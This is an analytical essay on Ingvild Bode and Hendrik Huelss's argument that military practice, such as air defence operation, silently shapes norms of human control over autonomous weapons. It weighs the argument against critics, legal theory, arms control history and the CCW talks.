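# Reception and criticism of Ingvild Bode's practice-based account of autonomous weapons norms

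## What do Bode and Huelss claim about how weapons norms arise?

Ingvild Bode is a professor of international politics at the University of Southern Denmark who studies how military uses of artificial intelligence change the written and unwritten rules on the use of force. She and Hendrik Huelss, a colleague there, argue that states make such rules both through negotiations and through the daily work of designing weapons, training people to use them and using them. Since 2020 she has pursued the idea in AutoNorms, a project that traces military practice in China, Japan, Russia and the United States and has about €1.5 million in funding from the European Research Council (Ruigrok 2026, *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*).

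An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. States have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which works by consensus. Bode and Huelss (2024) observed in *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Practical Normativity/Normality* that the group was still discussing rather than negotiating in February 2024. Much of the discussion concerns meaningful human control, the proposed requirement that people keep real, not merely formal, control over the use of force. The phrase is open to interpretation. The robotics scholar Noel Sharkey describes five levels of human supervision. At the highest level, a person deliberates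 about a specific target before attacking, while at a lower level, a program picks the target and gives a person a limited time to veto it.

In Bode and Huelss's argument, a norm is a shared understanding of what behaviour is appropriate, whether or not it is also law. A practice is a patterned way of doing things in a social setting, such as designing, training for or operating a weapon.

### Two complaints about earlier research

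Bode and Huelss began by criticizing constructivism, the school of International Relations that explains what states do partly by their shared ideas of proper conduct. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), they argued that constructivists look for new norms almost entirely in public deliberation, meaning open debate and negotiation about rules. In the best-known constructivist model, by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade a critical mass of states to embrace a new norm. Later scholars, notably Antje Wiener, studied how states go on disputing what a norm means. Bode and Huelss think that even this work keeps returning to norms that somebody has stated in public. Their example is research on nuclear and chemical weapons, where scholars have studied the debates that followed the world wars much more than how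 certain ways of using those weapons had come to seem appropriate in the first place.

Their other complaint is that constructivists have mostly studied fundamental norms, the publicly debated standards of what is morally or legally right, such as respect for human rights. Bode and Huelss add procedural norms, their term for standards of what works well inside an organisation. Their usual example is efficiency, and they also list obedience to orders, survival and defeating the enemy. An officer can judge a procedure correct because it is fast and respects the chain of command, without asking whether the public would approve.

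Wiener's typology of norms already includes a similar category, a bottom tier of "standardised procedures", which are specific and which people seldom contest on ethical grounds. Bode and Huelss adopt this category but object to its place in the ranking. In Wiener's scheme, as they read it, procedures only implement the fundamental norms above them, whereas Bode and Huelss want to study how procedures shape those norms. They also deny that procedures lack ethical content just because people seldom dispute them on ethical grounds. An undisputed procedure may be more powerful because hardly anyone outside the organisation is looking at it.

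### How a procedure changes a principle

Fundamental norms are general. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain, but somebody has to work out how to do this in practice. Bode and Huelss see two ways a procedural norm can then affect a fundamental one. It can change what people think satisfies the principle while the wording stays the same, or it can introduce a new standard that comes to dominate as the "right" way of doing things.

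Human control is the clearest example of the former. International initiatives on military AI keep committing states to some form of human control or oversight without settling how much is enough. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) argues that armed forces have been settling this for decades through the systems they build and use, and that they have settled on rather little control. This can happen without anyone rejecting the principle.

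In their 2018 article, Bode and Huelss list several pressures that push procedures toward greater autonomy. A weapon that must report to a person and wait for an answer is slower, and an enemy can interfere with the link. Machines can process more data than people and may be cheaper than soldiers in the long run. Once one state has the advantage, others feel pushed to follow. On Bode and Huelss's account, these calculations become a norm when what is useful inside the organisation turns into a belief about what is legitimate. In terms borrowed from James March and Johan Olsen, a "logic of consequences" spills over into a "logic of appropriateness". Protecting one's own troops makes this shift easy, since the military finds it efficient and the public finds it right. Bode and Huelss concede that some procedural norms work against autonomy, since armed forces are built around control, and that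 the US military has cancelled various autonomous weapons programmes after considerable investment.

Their evidence at this stage is the American drone programme. They argue that it set precedents for when killing is "appropriate" because, whatever its legal standing, it met military standards of effectiveness and partly matched what the public accepted in the "War on Terror". They cite a 2013 poll in which 75 per cent of American voters approved of drone strikes on people and targets deemed a threat to the United States. This evidence is suggestive, but only by analogy, because a person steers a drone and decides when it fires, and Bode and Huelss themselves insist that autonomous weapon systems are different in kind. They also present the central step of their argument as an assumption, writing "We assume" that practices can construct standards which become procedural norms once they are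 widespread. The 2018 article is a plan for research, and that research would have to establish the assumption.

### The book: weapons first, rules later

Four years later, Bode and Huelss (2022) turned the plan into a book, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*. They argue that autonomy in weapons already exists, and that while diplomats in Geneva debate what human control should mean, armed forces are setting a standard for acceptable control by operating older systems. They call this "silent norm-making", and their main case is air defence.

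The claim that autonomy is already here depends on a broad reading of the word. In 2018 Bode and Huelss wrote that fully autonomous weapons were not yet operational. Their book places weapons on a spectrum from remotely controlled drones to fully autonomous systems. It focuses mostly on the wide middle, where a machine does part of the work of finding, selecting or attacking a target while a person supervises. The norms they describe as already emerging are about this shared work, not about robots that fight alone. They complain repeatedly that "Terminator" imagery distracts people from the weapons that exist.

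One chapter covers four twentieth-century weapons. States regulated or banned submarines, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons only after using them in war. They prohibited the fourth, blinding lasers, before these were fully operational, through a CCW protocol in force since 1998. Bode and Huelss discuss landmines in the 2024 essay, and these too were regulated or banned only after use. Armies laid anti-personnel mines widely from the Second World War onward, public discussion under the CCW began in the 1970s, and the treaty banning them came in 1997.

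These cases support the point that weapons tend to be used before they are debated, and that a researcher who starts with the debate will miss decades of history. They give less support to the stronger point that a norm forms in the meantime. A time lag shows only that practice came first, and the eventual landmine treaty condemned what armies had long been doing. The lasers matter too, because diplomats acted before the practice began.

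The chapter on drones approaches the question through international law. Bode and Huelss distinguish a legal order, made of rules, from a wider normative order, which includes regular practices and the understandings of appropriateness that go with them. They argue that during the 2010s, states that used armed drones for targeted killing put forward competing interpretations of core legal standards such as imminence, which concerns how close an attack must be before a state may use force in self-defence. As a result, they say, states agreed considerably less on what those standards require than they had ten years earlier. Bode (2023), in *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, adds the "unwilling or unable" formula, which a state uses to justify striking a group on another country's territory on the grounds that the country will not or cannot deal with it. She says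 such practices do not amount to customary international law, the unwritten law that general state practice can create.

Drones are a slightly awkward example of silent norm-making, though, because governments publicly defended strikes in legal language, and Bode and Huelss themselves attribute much of the damage to those justifications. In the law-journal article, Bode addresses this by counting both public, discursive activity and hidden, operational activity as practice. That is reasonable, but it means the drone case alone cannot show what hidden practice does without public justification.

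### The mechanism, step by step

Bode (2023) examines hidden practice in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity* (*European Journal of International Relations*), which gives the most exact statement of how weapons norms are supposed to arise.

In Bode's account, norms start with people designing weapons, training personnel for them and operating them, at what she calls "sites unseen". Their choices can look purely technical. One design example in the 2024 essay by Bode and Huelss is the target profile, the set of conditions under which a weapon will apply force. In current systems this is a pattern of sensor data, such as a heat shape or a radar signature. A broad profile misses fewer intended targets but catches more unintended ones. Whoever decides which error rate is acceptable therefore makes a moral choice, and probably records it as an engineering parameter. Operating a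 system also involves assumptions, often unstated, about how far a person should trust its output.

Loitering munitions are an example of both design and use. Bode counts at least 15 militaries that have these expendable uncrewed aircraft, which hover over an area, find a target and explode on impact. Most manufacturers describe them as operating with a human in or on the loop, but many of the weapons appear to have a latent ability to attack without a human assessing the target. The anti-personnel models she examined with Tom Watts can stay in the air for between 15 minutes and six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres, so the precise target is unclear at launch. Bode interprets the emerging pattern of use as acceptance of a lower quality of control.

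Repetition then makes a practice seem ordinary. Bode calls this normality and distinguishes it from normativity, which is what people hold ought to be done. Bode and Huelss suggest that what seems ordinary can also shape what people think is right. Norm researchers usually assume the opposite order, in which states first agree on what is right and that agreement then shapes what is ordinary. Bode and Huelss draw on Michel Foucault, who described how the average can become the norm without any law behind it. Huelss had already applied this idea to machines in a 2020 article.

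According to Bode, repetition makes a reduced human role in specific decisions to use force ordinary. People remain in the process, but increasingly as supervisors who approve what a system proposes. In the interview with Ruigrok, she mentions operators who have as little as ten seconds to say yes or no. She finds that in the practices surrounding these weapons, this diminished capacity to decide counts as both "normal" and "appropriate".

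In the last step, the practice reaches the CCW talks in Geneva. Bode finds that participants ignored the emerging norm, distanced themselves from it or positively acknowledged it, rather than examining what existing weapons had done to human control. Bode and Huelss's 2022 book gives some idea of this, describing delegations that wanted to discuss only "fully" autonomous systems and portrayed older or semi-autonomous ones as acceptable. But it also describes states that brought up mines, air defence systems and armed drones precisely because these show how the human role has changed. That seems like at least some scrutiny, so Bode's finding is better read as a tendency than as a description of every participant.

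Bode and Huelss's account is weakest on how the "normal" becomes the "appropriate", since people can get used to a practice without thinking it right. So far, the account identifies where this change happens better than it explains how. Bode and Huelss recognise the distinction, but they call the two "sides of the same coin" and say that separating them in empirical work is typically infeasible. They ask for further detailed studies of how one turns into the other.

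### What the claim leaves standing

Bode and Huelss claim that practices create norms too, while accepting that norms grounded in international law shape what states do. In the 2024 essay they stress that humanitarian and human rights law applies to states building these weapons, though it is ambiguous enough to leave them a lot of room. Bode does not use "norm" as a term of approval. Her example to Ruigrok is slavery, which counted as a norm because people at the time considered it proper and ordinary, however wrong it looks now. She writes that the current norm on human control is "not intentional" and that various states built it up in increments over decades. She wants policymakers to replace it with explicit ethical choices.

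The claim has also grown firmer over time. In 2018 it was that autonomous weapon systems "may" shape norms. By 2023 it was that autonomous technologies "have shaped" how states think about human control. The later claim is about what has already happened, so it needs a different kind of evidence.

Bode and Huelss still consider treaties important, although they write in their 2018 article that practice will already shape ideas of what is appropriate whether or not states impose a ban. The same article warns that practice could make binding rules harder to agree, which suggests that they think such rules matter. In the book, they see important benefits in a treaty that expresses a moral desire to ban autonomous weapons, even one negotiated outside the CCW and probably without the United States, China and Russia. Bode told Ruigrok in 2026 that she still hoped for binding international law on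 military AI. She added that defence ministries would have to implement it through doctrine and training, with industry standards alongside.

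## Do scholars accept that practice can make norms?

Reviewers of Bode and Huelss's 2022 book mostly accept that military practice can shape norms. The most critical of them, a US naval officer, doubts that Bode and Huelss have explained how this happens or shown that it is dangerous.

In a book review for *International Journal*, Amelia Arsenault (2022) explains Bode and Huelss's argument partly as a response to deadlock at the UN. Governments disagree about what an autonomous weapon is, and some deliberately promote vague rules, so Bode and Huelss look for norms in what states do. Arsenault describes the danger slightly differently than they do, writing that autonomy threatens to erode an existing norm of meaningful human control. On Bode and Huelss's account, practice has defined that norm all along, so there may never have been a settled version to erode.

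The book catalogue 49th Shelf quotes a line from *International Journal* crediting Bode and Huelss with demonstrating that standards for using these weapons "have already emerged". It also quotes H-Net, whose reviewer called the book "pathbreaking", and the French journal *Politique étrangère*, whose reviewer repeats the point that air defence systems have gradually changed norms on force and human control. These lines were chosen to sell the book, so they are good evidence that reviewers liked it, but readers can learn little from them about how those reviewers would answer a sceptic.

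Bode's account should also interest scholars who study campaigns and negotiations. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer's 2021 article, which Bode cites on human control, compares the strategies of humanitarian disarmament campaigns. She also lists Rosert's earlier study of cluster munitions among research that focuses on deliberative forums. The two approaches look compatible, since campaigns could explain how a weapon reaches the agenda and practice could explain what governments then mean by "control".

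### Highley's objections

Commander Jason Highley, who reviewed the book for Air University Press, calls procedural norms a novel contribution and thinks the book shows how they interact with deliberative ones. But he compares the theory to a Jenga tower that wobbles with every log added or removed. His objections concern air defence, the theory and its politics.

Bode and Huelss describe a public-legal sphere, where governments argue about law, and a procedural-organisational sphere of armed forces and companies. Highley thinks they spend so long on the public-legal sphere that the links between the two become hard to see. He says they use UN charters and court rulings as a "crutch" while trying to move beyond legal frameworks. He suspects they have little choice, because implicit norms on these weapons have become explicit mainly through legal deliberation.

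This seems half right. Anyone who argues that practice has departed from the law has to say what the law was, so the amount of law in the book is not a flaw. Bode and Huelss also describe at least one link between practice and norms, when delegations in Geneva portrayed their older weapons as acceptable. But a government may defend a weapon because it is useful, without coming to believe that little human control is proper. To show the link properly, a researcher would have to trace one procedure from the organisation to a government's position, for example from a reaction time in a design document to the legal advice that later relies on it.

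Bode's later research depends less on legal texts, at least for human control. In her 2023 law-journal article, she draws on interviews with experts, a catalogue of 28 air defence systems and her own observation of the CCW talks from 2017 to 2021. For targeted killing, though, she still works from what international lawyers have written.

Highley also thinks that Bode and Huelss treat procedural norms as less legitimate than deliberative ones without showing why. His example is "technological solutionism", their name for the habit of responding to problems between people and machines with better technology. Highley replies that this is also a procedural norm by their own theory, and that it may fix those problems faster than diplomats would.

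Knowing that a norm came from inside an organisation does not tell us whether it is bad, and Bode and Huelss concede that some military procedures work against autonomy. In the passage Highley quotes, they appeal to human dignity, arguing that leaving life-and-death decisions to machines reduces people to objects. But this is an objection to what a particular norm permits, so it would apply equally to a treaty that permitted the same thing. To show that procedural norms are less legitimate as a class, they would need to argue from who has a say in making them. People whom a weapon may kill cannot contest an engineering parameter they have never heard of, and Bode and Huelss's account of hidden practice could support that argument.

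Highley's last complaint is that Bode and Huelss turn to advocacy. He says that they confirm their hypothesis, lament it, and then call for deliberative norms to stop the dilution of human control. He thinks this distracts from their main argument and risks the same alarmism they criticise in science-fiction portrayals of autonomous weapons. He adds that their advocacy would be more convincing if they had shown that non-deliberative processes are dangerous.

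The complaint does not refute the theory, because wanting a different outcome does not make an explanation false. But it does point toward a difficulty that Highley does not state. If practice shapes norms whether or not states agree on a ban, it is unclear why a treaty would help. Bode and Huelss can answer that treaties and practice influence each other, but then they need to explain when a treaty overrides practice and when practice undermines a treaty.

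Highley disputes the claim that procedural norms are doing harm, but he never denies that they exist. His argument about technological solutionism depends on their existence.

### When does a habit become a norm?

A more basic objection, not raised by Highley, concerns the step from what people usually do to what they think they ought to do. In 1961, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished habits from rules by how people react to someone who deviates. If most people in a town go to the cinema on Saturday nights, nobody reproaches someone who stays at home. But a man who keeps his hat on in church, where men bare their heads, can expect criticism that the others will think justified.

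The same test applies to weapons. A crew that usually accepts the computer's recommendation has a habit. It has a norm if a superior reprimands an operator for stopping to check and the rest of the crew thinks the reprimand is fair.

Bode broadens the usual definition of a norm to include both what people perceive as normal and procedural standards such as efficiency. She deliberately writes "understanding" where other constructivists write "standard".

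The procedural part of this is convincing. An engineer who rejects an interface because it is too slow is applying a standard, and colleagues who ignore that standard will be criticized. The wider definition also lets researchers find norms that nobody announces. Armed forces have little reason to declare publicly that a few seconds of human review is enough, and a definition that required such a declaration would miss the norm until diplomats discussed it.

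Normality is the riskier addition to the definition of a norm. People can break a standard, but it is much less clear what would count as breaking an understanding that something is ordinary. If being ordinary is enough to make something a norm, any regularity is a norm, and the claim that practices make norms is true by definition.

Bode partly guards against this by saying that not every practice produces or changes a norm, and that a practice's weight depends on how many states perform it and which ones. But a habit can be very widespread without being a norm.

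Bode treats targeted killing more strictly than her definition would require. She says the practice has not become a norm, or not yet. She names eight states that appear to carry out such killings regularly (her text gives the number as seven), and the United States and Israel account for most of the activity. Some lawyers interpret the silence of many other governments as consent, but Bode thinks it only adds to the uncertainty. She also notes that the United States and Israel would be very unlikely to accept everyone else doing the same, and that the American killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in 2020 caused controversy in a way that strikes on suspected terrorists often had not. She concludes that the contours of the norm against state-sponsored assassination are still intact. Her reasoning is close to Hart's test, since she considers how states react and what they would tolerate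 from others.

Bode requires less evidence for a norm on human control. At least 89 states operate air defence systems, some types of which have been in service since the 1970s, and she infers that a minimal standard of control has emerged through a largely silent process. But if silence cannot settle the question for targeted killing, it is hard to see why it should count for more here. The best available answer is that these states operate the systems themselves, whereas the governments that kept quiet about drone strikes were onlookers. That difference is real, but a state may buy a missile defence system simply because it needs to respond to fast missiles. The purchase does not show how crews use the system or whether anyone in that state thinks a small human role is right. Evidence of approval would have to come from elsewhere, such as what instructors correct in training.

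### Is it customary law?

International lawyers have their own version of this question because customary law requires a general practice that states accept as law. They can ask Bode whether she has found a new custom and, if not, why her finding matters. She answered in a German law journal, in a special issue on disputes over security norms, edited by Max Lesch and Christian Marxsen. Publication there gave her argument a legal audience, but it does not show that lawyers agree with her.

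Bode distinguishes "state practice", a legal term, from "state practices", which she uses in a broader, sociological sense. She concedes that the practices she studies are not uniform or widespread enough to be customary law, and that states do not consistently claim that a legal rule underlies them. Hidden practices are especially unlikely to qualify, because a government can hardly accept as law a procedure it does not know about.

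Bode argues that these practices can still change what the law does. The UN Charter prohibits force but allows self-defence, and what self-defence covers is open to argument. States therefore tend to describe their uses of force as self-defence, and other states can then use any new interpretation that goes unrefuted. When governments share an interpretation, they know what to expect of one another, and the law restrains them more. It restrains them less as interpretations multiply, even though the text stays the same. Bode calls the result a contested area, a mismatch between written law and what states treat as acceptable. She thinks such mismatches have helped make force a first resort rather than a last one.

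Bode disagrees on this point with Ian Hurd, a scholar of international law and politics who praised her book and whose work she otherwise relies on. As Bode describes his view, looking for a shared core of legal meaning is futile because no objective standard of legality exists. She replies that researchers can still track how widely states share an understanding. Her account depends on this claim, because without shared understandings there would be no norms for practice to make.

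Bode answers the objection about custom by claiming something weaker than customary law. As a result, her account of targeted killing mainly describes a loss of agreement, since she does not find that a new shared understanding has replaced the old one. On human control, she makes the stronger claim that practice has produced a standard. There is less law to compare this standard with because, in her words, a requirement for human control is in the law's "spirit rather than in the letter". Targeted killing, the better-documented legal case, therefore supports the idea that practice can undo a norm, but her argument about autonomous weapons depends on practice creating one.

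### Rules that came before the weapon

Some arms control norms also began with a text. In 1868, 19 states signed the St Petersburg Declaration, which banned explosive bullets before armies had used them widely. In the 1890s Britain began making the dum-dum bullet, which expanded inside the body instead of exploding. The government insisted that the declaration did not cover the bullet, but had trouble denying that it went against the declaration's spirit. The Hague conference of 1899 prohibited expanding bullets, and by 1907 Britain had accepted the ban, although some British officers still wanted to use them. An early, narrow rule had shaped how states judged a later weapon, despite the practice of a major military power.

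Aerial bombing is a harder case for everyone. States agreed in 1899 to a five-year ban on dropping projectiles from balloons, but the major powers let it lapse once aircraft looked useful. Jurists drafted rules on air warfare in 1923, which the governments concerned never adopted. All the major powers in the First World War bombed enemy cities, and the bombing in the Second World War was far worse. Yet repetition did not make bombing civilians acceptable, which counts against the idea that what is normal reliably becomes appropriate. The League of Nations invoked the unadopted rules in the 1930s to condemn bombing in Spain and China, and in 1977 states agreed on formal rules protecting civilians from air attack.

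The bombing case shows that a practice can be common, militarily valued and decades old without displacing the public standard it violates. Bode and Huelss, who accept that law also shapes conduct, could reply that practice prevailed over the standard for most of those decades, and that this is what mattered to the people being bombed. But a theory of how practice makes norms should still explain why this practice did not displace the standard.

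### What the Geneva talks show

At the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, states agreed to keep talking for two more years and "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but they did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

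The expert group finished three years of work on 4 September by adopting its final report by consensus, its chair told the preparatory committee, according to a United Nations transcript. The disagreement was over what to do next. Magnus Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants legal rules on AI weapons, describes how the wording changed over the final days in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He reports that a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and that supporters then gave up one phrase after another to keep Russia and the United States on board. By his account, the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions at about two in the morning, but both were removed by half past three after Russian objections.

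Bode and Huelss would expect another two years without rules, which would give armed forces more time to set standards through the weapons they use. But the CCW works by consensus, so one state can block a treaty for the sake of military advantage. Løvold's account does not depend on a norm made by practice. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* even suggests that many governments are unhappy with where practice is heading. Bode could fairly respond that a government may support a treaty in Geneva while its own crews work with very little control, so votes and speeches cannot settle the matter.

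The text that governments are now supposed to develop would be better evidence. The practice account will look much stronger if they define adequate human control as roughly what existing weapons already provide and can give no other reason for drawing the line there, but weaker if they demand changes to weapons already in service.

### Uptake by policymakers

Policy bodies have given Bode opportunities to present the idea. In May 2025 she wrote a note for the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, which the Dutch government had launched in 2023. Britain's foreign ministry funded the series. In the note, Bode calls states' public commitments to human control a soft legal norm, and the standard set by their patterns of use an implicit social norm. This is one of her clearer formulations, because it allows for military practice to differ from public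 commitments. The Commission states that the notes do not represent its views as a whole, so the note does not show that the Commission endorses her account.

The other example is AutoPractices, a project in which Bode's team tries to use practice to strengthen human control. *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025), prepared with Bode, maps practices that might preserve human agency in military AI. Bode's own Center for War Studies published the document, though the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute hosts it and has a researcher on the team. The team surveyed and interviewed experts, then held two workshops. By July 2025 the project had involved 47 people, including lawyers, engineers, campaigners and current and former military personnel.

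The participants' suggestions cover the whole life of a system. They say developers should build interfaces that let users see when something is not working as planned, and armed forces should revise or retire systems that fail to meet the political, legal and ethical aims set for them. They also warn against reducing human decisions to a veto or nominal approval. Bode makes a similar complaint about existing weapons.

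This does not test the theory, though it makes sense if the theory is right, since people who made a norm through design and training could presumably remake it the same way. The team chose participants for their expertise, the participants spoke only for themselves, and the questionnaire left "practices" undefined so that they could interpret the word as they liked. Nadibaidze describes the map as a transitional document towards a practical toolkit, due in December 2025. A defence ministry changing its training or procurement because of this work would be stronger evidence of uptake.

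## Does the evidence show that practice has weakened human control?

Most of the evidence comes from air defence systems, which use radars, guns and missiles against attacking aircraft and missiles. Bode and the International Relations scholar Tom Watts studied these systems in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), published with the campaign group Drone Wars UK. They argue that the people supervising the systems often keep formal authority over the final decision but lack the time and knowledge to make it properly, and that states have come to accept this.

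The practice-based argument combines three claims: that operators had little real control in particular incidents, that such limited control is common, and that armed forces consider it appropriate. Accident reports can support the first claim. The second requires evidence from ordinary operations. Doctrine, training and reactions to failures bear on the third.

### The catalogue

Half of the study is a catalogue of 28 air defence systems. At least 60 states have operated one or more of them. Eleven are close-in weapons, the last line of defence for a ship or base. Another eleven protect a wider area, and six intercept ballistic missiles. For each system, Bode and Watts describe what it can do automatically and how upgrades have changed it. They also record how fast it can go from detecting a target to attacking it in automatic mode and how many targets it can handle at once, as rough indicators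 of how much opportunity a person has to intervene.

In automatic mode, several close-in weapons, including the Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly respond in about six seconds. The Russian S-400 reportedly takes nine or ten and can engage up to 36 targets at once. An operator can't check much in six seconds, but these figures don't show how often crews choose automatic mode or how much time they usually have.

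Bode and Watts compiled the catalogue from manufacturers' marketing, defence ministries' factsheets, think-tank reports, news coverage and existing databases. They acknowledge that they had not watched anyone test or operate the systems, and that many technical details are secret. Companies and governments also use the word "autonomous" in different ways, which they found a particular problem for Chinese systems. Manufacturers may exaggerate to customers, and neither they nor ministries are likely to publicise failed tests. The rules of engagement, which govern when a crew may fire, are also opaque and change with the conflict, so a system may have automatic features that its crews do not use. Bode and Watts therefore ask readers to treat the entries as indicative rather than definite.

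So the catalogue is decent evidence that the capability is widespread, and much weaker evidence about what crews do with it.

The word "weakened" is also open to question, because it implies that people once had more control. Bode and Watts describe naval gunners in the Second World War who tracked aircraft by hand, even when the gunsight corrected their aim. Faster aircraft and missiles then left less time to respond. After Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with anti-ship missiles in 1967, the United States developed Phalanx, a ship's gun that can find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. This history suggests that people have become less involved in shooting at aircraft. The loss is less clear for fast missiles, because a gunner aiming by hand would have had little chance of stopping one, so some of the control that Bode and Watts describe as lost may never have existed.

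### What happened with the Patriot

The other half of the study examines five failures in detail. Bode and Watts chose failures partly because the coverage of them includes more information about the operators than they could find for most systems in the catalogue.

The most detailed case is the Patriot, an American missile system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F-18 on 2 April, killing three aircrew. On 25 March a Patriot also locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot responded by attacking the battery.

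A Patriot's radar tracks airborne objects, and its software classifies them by features such as flight profile and point of origin. The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery then sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer. It got no reply, and the crew fired. The British inquiry found that the classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than the known threat from Iraq. It also listed the Tornado's identification equipment as a factor.

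The crew had about one minute to decide and lacked information that others in the US Army had. Bode and Watts draw on John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the Patriot for many years. The Army knew before the war that the classification software was not fully reliable, but it kept promising a technical fix instead of explaining the weakness to crews. The friend-or-foe query had performed poorly in many training exercises, and a Pentagon task force later said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The Army had also become so confident in the automatic mode that it reduced crews' training and experience. According to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, the person who made the decision on the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training.

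Bode and Watts argue that meaningful human control requires operators to understand how the system picks targets, including its known weaknesses, to understand the situation around them, and to be able to question the system's output. The lieutenant had a wrong label on a screen, no answer from the aircraft, and no proper warning that either could mislead. It is hard to call that control, and the case is the best evidence in the study.

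It is unclear whether the Patriot fired automatically in the Tornado case. Bode and Watts write that the United States used the Patriot in both Gulf Wars in automatic mode, which lets it fire without further human action. But according to the British account, the crew launched the missile. The case is therefore better evidence that a person approved a bad recommendation than that a machine fired on its own.

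Bode and Watts link this event to a norm partly through an American law, which they say has required an "affirmative human decision" since 1987 before systems like the Patriot can use lethal force. Nobody has defined the phrase, and Hawley says that having a "warm body" at the console more or less satisfies it. Specialists have long known that people are bad at supervising automated systems, yet armed forces have continued to automate. Bode and Watts conclude that states have "implicitly accepted" a compromised human role, and that this acceptance is an emerging norm.

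That conclusion again depends on inferring approval from continued use. But the Army kept promising a technical fix, which suggests that it saw the unreliable software as a defect.

### The three airliners

The other cases involve civilian aircraft, and they are weaker evidence about automation.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, an air defence system that can track many targets at once. The captain decided to fire four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. His crew had told him it was descending, although Aegis correctly displayed it as climbing. Aegis added to the confusion by automatically changing the airliner's track number. The captain didn't know this, or that the old number now belonged to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. The Pentagon's investigation nevertheless found that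 Aegis had performed as designed. A nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, had the same radar data but no Aegis, and its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a combat aircraft.

In July 2014 a Russian-made Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. Bode and Watts concede that the degree of human control is uncertain. The launch vehicle was apparently working without its usual command vehicle and main radar, so the crew probably could not tell what they were shooting at. Their mistake seems to have come more from missing equipment than from too much automation.

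In January 2020 an Iranian crew using a Tor-M1 system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176 people. The crew had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data, had received warnings of incoming cruise missiles, and could not reach their superiors. By any reasonable standard they had little control. But nobody has established publicly whether the system was in automatic mode. Iran said the crew mistook the airliner for a cruise missile. Bode and Watts themselves think this explanation suggests manual operation, because the software should have been able to distinguish the two.

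### Highley's objections

Bode and Huelss's 2022 book also bases its air defence chapter on five failures. Highley, the naval officer who reviewed the book, argues that human failure was the root cause of all five, so they are weak evidence about autonomy. He thinks some of them even support the argument for autonomous weapons, whose supporters hope that machines will avoid human mistakes.

Highley's objection fits the *Vincennes* fairly well but fits the Patriot badly, because the Patriot's software had mistaken an aircraft for a missile before the crew made any decision. Highley could reply that people wrote the software's criteria, but then every machine failure would count as a human failure, and we could learn nothing about autonomy from the objection. Bode and Watts argue that blaming the operator hides how design and training made the operator likely to fail. They have documents to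 support this for the Patriot but are mostly guessing about Flight 17.

Highley also doubts that air defence systems are autonomous at all. Bode and Huelss define autonomy as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input, and he points out that people provide input when they design and program the system. If that counts as input, no machine could be autonomous. Bode and Huelss write that these systems could in principle attack without further human intervention but do not currently do so. This is somewhat at odds with the claim that the Patriot ran in automatic mode in two wars, but it shows that their argument is mainly about supervised machines.

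His argument about Aegis is stronger. In automatic mode, he says, it fights only as people have instructed it to, and they can turn that mode off at any time. Bode and Watts accept that people exercise some control by limiting a weapon's targets, location and time of use, but they think the decision at the moment of firing matters more. The Patriot case gives them some support, because its software also followed criteria written by people, and those criteria were too broad. The crew's ability to leave automatic mode helps only if they have some reason to suspect a mistake.

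Highley adds that Aegis is not a black box, because people can find out afterwards exactly why it acted as it did. This seems right, and it matters for assigning responsibility and fixing faults. It let investigators establish what the displays on the *Vincennes* had shown, but it could not help the captain during those four minutes.

Highley's remaining objection is that Bode and Huelss focus on five failures, most of them in the confusion of combat, and ignore a much larger number of successes. Bode and Watts had already answered the point about combat by saying that war is when armed forces expect to use these weapons. They also give a failure rate of 18 per cent for the Patriot, which hit friendly aircraft in two of its 11 engagements in the 2003 operation. They give no comparable rate for the other systems, and Highley gives no figures for the successes.

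Even a good success rate would not show that operators were in control, because a crew that approves every recommendation will do very well as long as the machine is right. The informative cases are those in which the machine was wrong and an operator noticed in time, but neither side has collected them. Bode and Watts say their cases are representative of other disasters, but one of their examples is Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which a Soviet fighter pilot shot down in 1983.

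Highley is right that the book exaggerates when it says nobody has questioned autonomy in air defence. The 2021 study cites Hawley, the Pentagon task force and a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch. He also suggests that public debate would have exposed any real weakening of human control by now, but that doesn't follow, because Bode's theory predicts that such changes will attract little public attention.

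### When a person makes things worse

Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa, raises a different problem in *What's Wrong with Wanting a “Human in the Loop”?* (2022), which does not discuss Bode. Davidovic argues that some systems, such as a ship's self-defence system that has to react faster than any human can, may work better without a person approving each attack. If testing showed that they did, Davidovic says, it would be very hard to defend keeping the person there for the sake of safety.

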